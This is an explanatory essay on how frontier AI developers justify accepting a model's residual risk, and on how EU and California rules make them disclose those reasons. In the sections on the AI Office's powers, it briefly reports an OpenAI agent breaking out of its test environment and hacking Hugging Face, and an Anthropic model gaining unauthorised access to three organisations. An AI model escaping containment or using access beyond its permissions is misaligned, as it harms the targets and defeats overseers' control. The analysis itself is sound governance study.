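# How frontier AI developers justify accepting a model's remaining risk, and how outsiders can check the justification

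## What a developer must justify when it accepts a model's remaining risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them. A model that helps a student with chemistry or a programmer with a bug may also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and a model that works with little supervision may do damage nobody asked for. Developers therefore test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering and monitoring its use, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights (the files that hold what it learned in training) from theft.

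No set of safeguards removes all of a model's risk, and what remains is called the residual risk. A developer that releases the model, or keeps using it inside the company, accepts this risk for itself and for everyone the model might harm. Its reasons for doing so make up its acceptability justification. They concern what the model can do, what the safeguards stop, what people outside the company are likely to attempt, and how much risk a company may fairly impose on others. Laboratory tests can help check only a few of these reasons, so anyone who wants to check the justification has to separate them first.

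### From evidence to decision

Older industries follow a settled order when they justify accepting a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation sets its criteria, identifies and analyses the risks, compares the result with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it meets them. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), likewise treats risk assessment as a multi-step process that runs through a model's whole life. For a frontier model, the argument has six parts: a threat model, evidence of capability, evidence about safeguards, an estimate of the remaining risk, an acceptance criterion, and the decision to proceed.

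A hypothetical model gives some help with biology. It explains laboratory methods well and can often identify why a user's experiment failed.

The threat model describes who or what could cause which harm, and by what route. Here it might be a person with an ordinary science degree and no specialist colleagues, who tries to grow a known pathogen and turns to the model whenever the work goes wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar threshold, which is meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could manage using the tools of 2021. The developer must also decide how bad a harm has to be before it counts. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its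 legal duties, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A developer that draws its threat model narrowly has less to justify later, so this choice is as important to check as any test result.

Evidence of capability comes mostly from tests. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from forming the idea and acquiring materials to releasing the agent. OpenAI uses a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Trying to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Automated tests come first, and expert probing or laboratory studies may follow. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompting or tools may bring out more.

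Evidence about safeguards must show that something blocks the route to harm described in the threat model. OpenAI lists three claims a developer might make about malicious users: that the model refuses their requests and withstands attempts to trick it, that monitoring catches them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. For the biology model, the safeguard might be a filter on questions about dangerous pathogens, with an exemption for laboratories the developer trusts. The developer would also have to justify that exemption.

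The developer uses these to estimate the residual risk, usually as some combination of the harm's severity and likelihood. The estimate also depends on facts that no test of the model or the filter can supply, such as how many people would try to cause the harm and how many would give up at obstacles that advice does not remove, like getting hold of materials. Ziosi and colleagues describe this kind of modelling for frontier AI as at an early stage, with little or no historical data for some of the worst outcomes. Often the developer can honestly give only a word like "moderate" and explain the reasoning behind it.

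The acceptance criterion sets how much residual risk is too much. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, a figure set by the regulator, not the manufacturer. Frontier developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that an ability is only a proxy for a risk, because it leaves out the threat landscape and other factors that determine whether harm follows. Capability thresholds also don't specify how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. On that question, OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains whether it believes the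 benefits justify the risks. Two careful people could apply either standard to the same evidence and disagree.

The last step is to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses this risk and makes a recommendation. Senior management then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The developer can release the model to everyone, restrict access, wait, or add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

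A developer decides more than once whether to accept a model's remaining risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. For a biology model that relies on a filter, one such condition would be the publication of a way to bypass the filter.

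### Four statements that are easy to confuse

"The model cannot do X" is a claim about ability. "The risk is low" is a claim about what will probably happen. "The risk is acceptable" is a value judgment, and "we followed our policy" is a claim about the company's conduct. It is easy to treat one of these claims as if it established another, and the biology model shows why that is a mistake.

Suppose a model is good at explaining failed experiments, but tests show convincingly that it cannot take a novice from an idea to a working pathogen. The risk may still not be low, because the tests covered only novices. A trained microbiologist who is stuck at one step needs help with only that step, and the model could provide it by explaining why the experiment failed.

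A claim that a model "cannot" do something is also less certain than it sounds. When Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For some models, developers can no longer make the claim. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach its highest cybersecurity threshold, so it has to justify releasing Astra on grounds other than a lack of ability.

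Suppose the risk from the biology model really is low because few people would try to misuse it, most of them would fail anyway, and the filter stops most of the rest. Whether that risk is acceptable still depends on how bad a rare success would be, who would suffer from it, and what it would take to reduce the risk further. Safety engineers often require that a risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Even a low risk fails that test if the developer has a better filter ready and leaves it switched off to save a little money on computing. A developer may also concede that a risk is considerable and still accept it for the sake of the model's benefits.

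The risk can also be acceptable when the developer has broken its own policy. Suppose the policy requires outside biologists to review the model before release, but the company releases it a week before they finish. If the biologists then find nothing wrong, the decision was sound, but the company made it without the grounds its policy required.

For an outsider, the more worrying case is a developer that follows its policy faithfully while the risk is unacceptable. If the policy covers only novices, staff can complete every test, report and sign-off and still leave the microbiologist's route open. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it kept to its policy's main procedural commitments, and it states that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result is therefore evidence that Anthropic followed its policy, but not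 that the risk was low or acceptable.

### The documents that carry the reasons

A developer gives its reasons in several documents for different readers. The most general is the safety framework, a standing policy for the developer's staff and the public. The developer ideally writes it before the models it will govern exist, and revises it from time to time. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework, nine of which included capability thresholds.

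OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework is its own approach to the most serious risks, and since May 2026 the Frontier Governance Framework has explained how the company's practices line up with the law (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

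Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI staff write a capabilities report containing the test results and, if the model needs safeguards, a safeguards report. In the safeguards report, they match each route to harm with the measures against it, give evidence of how well those measures work, assess the residual risk and note the limits of their information. Both reports are internal and go to the Safety Advisory Group before deployment. For the public, OpenAI publishes a system card with each new model, covering its tests, safeguards and safety findings.

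Anthropic also writes a Risk Report every three to six months, independent of its release schedule. The report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and gives the full one to its board and at least 200 employees. It says the report shares much of its content with the system cards but also assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report is therefore meant to contain the whole argument, while a system card may contain mostly test results.

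Developers also prepare Model Reports and state filings. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, a developer that has signed the Code must provide the report before placing a model on the market. Signing is voluntary. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting call the Code a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. State filings are documents that a developer publishes or sends to officials under state law. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework on its website and to report certain safety incidents to the authorities within set deadlines.

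A developer may also present its reasons as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases since the Hugging Face breach. Ziosi and colleagues are wary of the format because it developed around mature technologies. They add that no safety case can rule out unknown risks, so a tidy one may create a false sense of safety.

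### Disclosure, verification and contestation

The developer writes all of these documents itself and holds most of the evidence, including records of how people use the model, details of the filters and the results of unpublished tests. OpenAI tests a version of its model that hardly ever refuses requests, but the version it releases to the public refuses more often. When only employees use a model, outsiders may not know that the developer decided to accept its remaining risk.

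The developer also gains from release, because a new model brings in revenue and keeps the company level with its competitors, while much of any harm would fall on other people. Anthropic acknowledges that work on reducing risk "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Even if the developer acts in good faith, when the same team writes the threat model and designs the tests, a danger it overlooks in the threat model will probably be missing from the tests too.

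The word "transparency" is often used for disclosure, verification and contestation, which should be kept separate. Disclosure means that the developer states its reasons. Verification means that someone else checks those reasons against the evidence. Contestation means that someone can show the reasons are wrong, and the developer then has to answer, correct its claim, add a safeguard or withdraw the model.

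For the biology model, disclosure would be a published statement that novices gain little from it and that its filter blocks most dangerous questions. Verification would require outside biologists to repeat the tests and try to get past the filter. If they got past it and the developer changed nothing, there would be verification without contestation. Contestation can also happen with little verification, as when a journalist gets past the filter at home and the resulting story forces the developer to act.

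Anthropic's policy would let outside reviewers check a Risk Report without giving them control over the company's decision. Reviewers would see the report with almost no redactions and could publish their disagreements, including concerns about the company's conduct. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the review procedure does not require them to change course when a reviewer disagrees. Anthropic says it intends the reviewers' judgments to matter to the public and its own employees, so their influence would depend on whether those people take notice.

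Outsiders can check some of the four statements much more easily than others. With enough access, they could rerun the biology tests or find out who signed which report and when. But they can check whether the remaining risk is acceptable only if the developer set a usable criterion beforehand. Otherwise, they can only argue that the developer should have reached a different answer. Anthropic itself thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which of those arguments are adequate.

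## What the EU Code of Practice requires developers to tell the AI Office

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to tell the AI Office their criterion for accepting risk and explain how they applied it. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones, whose harms could spread widely through the EU. Commitment 4 covers the decision to accept a risk, and Commitment 7 covers the Model Report, in which the developer defends that decision.

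### Setting the criterion

Under Commitment 4, a signatory describes and justifies in its safety framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must always define "tiers", which are levels marked mainly by what a model can do, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the signatory may use another kind of criterion if tiers don't fit.

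For the hypothetical biology model, one tier might begin where the model can guide a novice through growing a known pathogen. The developer must state in broad terms which safeguards it would need at that tier. It must also justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Most capability thresholds don't establish this. But the Code of Practice sets no maximum probability of harm and no limit on deaths or damage, so the developer must still set its own standard, and it may estimate the risk in words rather than numbers.

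The signatory must also leave a safety margin when it applies the criterion, to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that people may get around. Suppose the biology model completes six of ten laboratory tasks and the tier begins at eight. A cautious developer might treat the tier as beginning at seven, because a user with better tools could get more out of the model than the developer's testers did. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure for it either.

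A signatory must confirm its framework before it places the model on the market, but it can do so as late as two weeks before, when it may already know most of the test results. It may also revise the framework later. Each revision needs a changelog that explains what changed and why, and the AI Office must get unredacted access within five business days. If a developer moved a tier because its new model had crossed it, there would be a record of the move. That gives some protection, but the chapter sets no waiting period before the developer can rely on the new tier.

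Measure 4.2 commits signatories to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Where necessary, they must also restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model. This commitment is stronger than a promise to weigh the risks, but the company that wants to release the model also decides whether its risks are acceptable.

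### The reasons for proceeding

The developer defends that determination in the Model Report, under a heading that Samwald and colleagues call "Reasons for proceeding". It must provide "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", with details of the safety margins. Reporting only low test scores, or only that staff had followed the framework, would not meet this requirement, because the AI Office is entitled to an argument that the risks are acceptable.

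The developer must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would no longer hold. This list may be the most useful item in the report for anyone who wants to contest the decision later. If the biology developer has written that its justification fails once someone can reliably bypass the filter, the AI Office can point to that condition when a bypass appears instead of reopening the whole argument. The developer then has to update the report. A developer could weaken the list by including only remote or vague conditions, so the AI Office would need to check it on first receiving it.

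Finally, the developer must describe how it made the decision. It must say whether input from external actors, including governments, informed the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators' findings informed it. The developer doesn't have to give outsiders any influence, and it can meet the requirement by truthfully reporting that it consulted nobody.

### The evidence that goes with them

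The AI Office can use the rest of the Model Report to test those reasons. The developer describes the model's design, training and abilities, the versions available, and how the model has been used and is expected to be used. The developer also supplies the rules it wants the model to follow, including the topics on which the model should refuse requests and the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

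For each systemic risk, the developer sets out its threat modelling, risk estimate and assumptions about use. It also compares the risk the model poses when safeguards are in place with the risk it poses at its full ability. This would show the AI Office how much the developer's case for accepting the risk depends on the safeguards. If a biology model is dangerous without its filter, a small flaw in the filter matters a great deal.

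The developer must provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests and how hard it tried to draw out the model's ability. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples are useful because a model can fail a task because it couldn't do it, because it refused, or because the test software broke, and someone reading the outputs can often tell which. Five samples are too few to explain the score on a large test, but they give the AI Office a reason to ask for more.

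Signatories also describe their safeguards and the limits of those safeguards, how they protect the model's weights, and how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. They report changes that affect risk management more widely, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

Signatories must normally involve independent evaluators as well as their own testers. An evaluator may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, and says evaluators should use a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The developer attaches the evaluators' available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators decide whether to publish them. If the developer searched early and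 found nobody qualified, it may proceed without an evaluator, but it must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Deadlines and exceptions

Developers must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact only what national security law requires. The chapter does not require them to wait for the AI Office to read or approve the report before releasing the model.

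The developer can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must still immediately send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes to the risk landscape, but the test results and the evaluators' reports can follow. The public may therefore be using the model for about three weeks before the AI Office receives most of the evidence for the developer's conclusion.

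The gap is longer when a company uses a model internally. Measure 4.2 covers a model's development and use as well as its release, but the Model Report is due only when the model reaches the market. A company could rely on a powerful model for its own research for months before it had to justify that decision to the AI Office.

After release, the developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. A serious incident, a near miss, a better testing method or a condition the developer itself listed could give it such grounds. If the developer changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide a new version of the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable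 one will replace it within a month.

Developers face fewer requirements for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares it with a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no known difference or new route to harm that would materially raise the risk. The developer then doesn't need independent evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary, but it must still justify the comparison in its Model Report.

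This exception makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, and a model that advances the frontier could hardly qualify. Its weak point is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as the safe reference model without having gone through the chapter's assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

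### How little the public must see

The Code requires developers to tell the public much less than they tell the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The published summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level.

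That minimum does not include the developer's reasons for proceeding. A developer could publish a paragraph on its biology tests and another on its filter without explaining why it judged the remaining risk acceptable, how large its safety margin was, or what would prove that judgment wrong. The Code requires developers to give these reasons, the most important part of the argument, only to the AI Office. Some companies choose to publish more, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports, and California's SB 53 separately requires some publication.

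### Who has to comply

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, but does not break the list down by chapter. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic, by signing, committed to mitigate risks, report safety incidents and take corrective measures. The Safety and Security chapter covers all three.

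A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has the legal duties in the AI Act. For a model with systemic risk, it must test the model, including by trying to break its safeguards, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from attack. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, explains that a provider can follow the Code or find another way to comply on the subjects its chapters cover. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

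Signatories have promised to give the AI Office their reasons for proceeding, in a set format, around the day of release. The AI Office may have to ask developers who haven't signed for their reasons, and it may not know what to ask for until the model is in use.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can now request information and documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

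If the AI Office doubted the biology developer's claim that novices gain little from the model, it could first ask for more samples from the tests, then for the records of key decisions, which signatories must keep track of for such requests. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require the developer to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September 2026 that the Commission could also "withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

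Sources disagree on the maximum fine for not cooperating. Mondaq puts it at 3% or €15 million for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation, while Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts it at 1% or €7.5 million. Both cite Article 101 of the Act. Mondaq connects the lower figures to a different article, on providers of AI systems, which may explain the discrepancy. For a large developer, the difference could be hundreds of millions of euros, which affects how much it would risk by withholding an embarrassing document.

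The AI Office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, so the earlier date is more likely. Also on 26 August, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

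Most of that number seems to concern copyright. Euractiv describes separate safety requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that these did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The requests covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, how developers respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The answers could reveal a weak safeguard or an evaluator who had too little access. Virkkunen did not mention acceptance criteria or reasons for proceeding, the parts of a Model Report where the developer justifies accepting the remaining risk.

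In August, the Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. In October, Virkkunen confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews connected the requests to two incidents that summer, in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen again described the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring, so these may have been the August requests or new ones.

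Both incidents happened during testing, and whether the Act covers testing is disputed. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, believe the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. Punto Informatico reported that a Commission official said it won't apply the rules to testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If the lawmakers are right, the AI Office could lack legal power over decisions that signatories have promised to justify under Measure 4.2. Even on the Commission's reading, the office's power would begin only after a model had escaped, too late to prevent a bad decision to run the test.

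### One regulator as the reader

There are good reasons to keep much of a Model Report confidential. Details of how a filter fails would help people get past it, and attackers could learn from published biology tests which questions matter. Developers must also tell the AI Office their plans for the next six months, which competitors would like to see. If everything were public, company lawyers would have a reason to remove the doubts and near misses that a regulator most needs to know about. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what signatories send, and in return the AI Office gets an almost unredacted document that it would struggle to get otherwise.

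However, the arrangement depends on a reader with the skill and time to find the flaws. The New Indian Express puts the AI Office at around 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few for the risks. The newspaper also reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. During such a wait, the AI Office can read the developer's account of its tests but can't repeat them. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

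Outsiders also can't tell whether a Model Report persuaded the AI Office, drew objections that the developer then addressed, or went unread, so they can't judge how well the regulator is doing. Regnier said that companies had handed over information because of the EU's rules, but declined to give details. This secrecy is more troubling because Washington opposes regulation of the sector and might put pressure on the AI Office. If the office decided not to pursue a weak justification, the public would see little sign of it.

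Whether a risk is acceptable is partly a value judgment. AI Office staff may be much better than the public at judging whether a biology test was sound, but they have no such advantage in deciding how high a chance of a rare disaster people should have to bear for a useful product. Virkkunen's standard seems stricter than the Code's. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her view that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Under the Code, a developer may release a model with dangerous abilities if it can argue that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. People can reasonably disagree about which standard is right, but they need to see the developer's argument to judge a particular release.

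Developers have a much stronger case for keeping their evidence secret than for keeping their reasons secret. A developer could publish its acceptance criterion, an outline of its justification and most of the conditions that would invalidate it, while disclosing the filter's weaknesses and the test questions only to the AI Office. Some conditions would need vague wording, but readers could still learn whether the justification depended on the model's limited ability or on a single filter.

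The AI Office also has sources of information besides the developer. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that a Model Report is misleading can alert it. Mondaq explains that businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a statutory right to complain, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry. These channels work best for people with inside knowledge. An independent biologist who could spot a mistake in the developer's reasoning may never get to read that reasoning.

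## What California and New York require developers to publish and file

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer gives the AI Office its reasons for accepting a model's remaining risk, but may tell the public almost nothing about them. California's SB 53 makes more information public because developers must post most of what it requires on their own websites. But a developer can fully comply with SB 53 without explaining to anyone why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

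### The risks and companies that SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight.

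The hypothetical biology model falls under this definition if its advice on failed experiments is as good as an expert's. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model step by step probably falls outside it, because a human is supervising the model.

The definition also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, such as in a textbook. But the other source can't be a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't use this exclusion by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same information.

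Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer". A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents, avoid false statements and respect the Act's whistleblower protections.

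### What developers publish and what they file

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework covers the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. Anyone can therefore see that a developer has changed a threshold and read its explanation, whereas the Code of Practice guarantees this information only to the AI Office.

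The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, and can include it in the system card. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It doesn't have to say how long the evaluators had, which version of the model they tested or whether they were free to publish their findings.

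A model that only employees use needs no transparency report, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties. Instead, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that responds to disasters, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. No clause sets how many assessments the developer must make or how thorough they must be, so its only firm obligation is to do what it promised in its own framework.

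The office must keep the summaries of internal-use risk confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must review reports of serious incidents but doesn't have to review the summaries. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Neither annual report has to cover the summaries, so the law doesn't require an official public account of them.

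### Whether a developer must give its reasons

In its framework, the developer must describe how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. This clause comes closest to requiring a justification. Readers can learn from the description that a review takes place and perhaps who carries it out. But the developer decides what counts as adequate, and it doesn't have to explain its conclusion about any particular model.

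SB 53's clause on transparency reports requires only summaries of the assessments and "the results of those assessments". The word "acceptable" does not appear in the Act. Developers must justify only changes to their frameworks and redactions. The legislature declared in the Act's opening findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but those findings impose no duty.

For the biology model, the developer could report that it tested the model under its framework with help from an outside laboratory, that the model crossed a threshold, and that the developer added a filter. This would probably be enough to comply, but a reader still wouldn't know how much risk remained with the filter in place, or why the developer thought that was low enough.

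A developer must comply with its own framework, so it can create a stricter duty for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, promises to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A developer that made the same promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53 would break state law if it then gave no explanation. But this gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise little. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, as saying that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them.

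### The clauses that lawmakers dropped

California's lawmakers had considered requiring much more. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 began as a narrower transparency bill, but its July 2025 version would still have required developers to publish "the reasoning behind the large developer's decision to deploy the foundation model", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

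At first, this clause applied only if releasing the model would pose a catastrophic risk. The committee's amendments appear to remove that condition, so developers would have had to explain every release the bill covered. They would also have had to explain why their evidence supported their test results. The final law is weaker on several points.

| Subject | Bill with the July 2025 committee amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
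|---|---|---|
| Decision to release | Developer publishes its reasoning, how it decided and the limits of its assessments | No requirement to give reasons |
| Outside evaluators | Developer discloses their access, their independence and any limits on what they may reveal | Developer summarises the extent of their involvement |
| Internal-use assessments | Developer publishes them on its website | Developer sends confidential summaries to the state |
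| Cyberattacks | Covers a model that carries out or assists in an attack | Covers attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | No requirement |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated and knowing violations that create a grave danger | $1 million per violation |

The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, had defended the clause on reasoning. It cited the expert group Newsom convened after his veto, which argued that access to safety cases shows how developers justify their decisions. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups wanted to drop the new transparency report. In a letter, they proposed that developers instead use their existing model cards, with a high-level summary of evaluations and any third-party involvement. The final law is close to this proposal, though the letter may not have been the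 cause.

The trade groups also warned that detailed disclosures would help attackers, and compared such disclosures to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. This is a good reason to withhold details of how a developer protects its weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold the argument for releasing a model, as is also true of the EU's Model Reports.

The audit clause would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and identified any parts of the protocol too unclear to assess for compliance. Identifying those parts would have addressed the incentive to write vague promises. Developers would have had to provide any material the auditor reasonably needed, and the auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the Attorney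 General.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the public shouldn't rely on developers to assess themselves. It also cited the expert group's claim that outside assessors bring more people, more varied backgrounds and independence from the developer. The main argument against mandatory audits was that hardly anyone was ready to carry them out. Commenters on the expert group's draft pointed to an immature field, missing standards and the difficulty of getting access to models. The committee replied that a legal requirement would help create a market for auditors, and that a start date of 2030 would give it four years to grow.

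The objection about readiness is a better argument for delaying audits than for having none, and the bill already included a delay. But the audits would have done less than the committee implied when it argued for them. They would have tested whether a developer followed its own policy, so a developer with a clear but lax policy could have passed every year.

The audit clause was removed before the bill passed. Plural's *SB 53*, a record of the bill's progress, lists further amendments on 2 and 5 September. At a hearing on 11 September, Bauer-Kahan said the bill had changed substantially since July, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 59 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

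### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act doesn't give any agency a right to demand that text, although the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

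The redaction rules affect the framework more than the transparency report. A developer that redacts a paragraph must show that it has removed something and explain why. But the transparency report need only contain summaries, so a developer can usually leave out an awkward finding without redacting anything. A different clause covers omissions that make the summary misleading.

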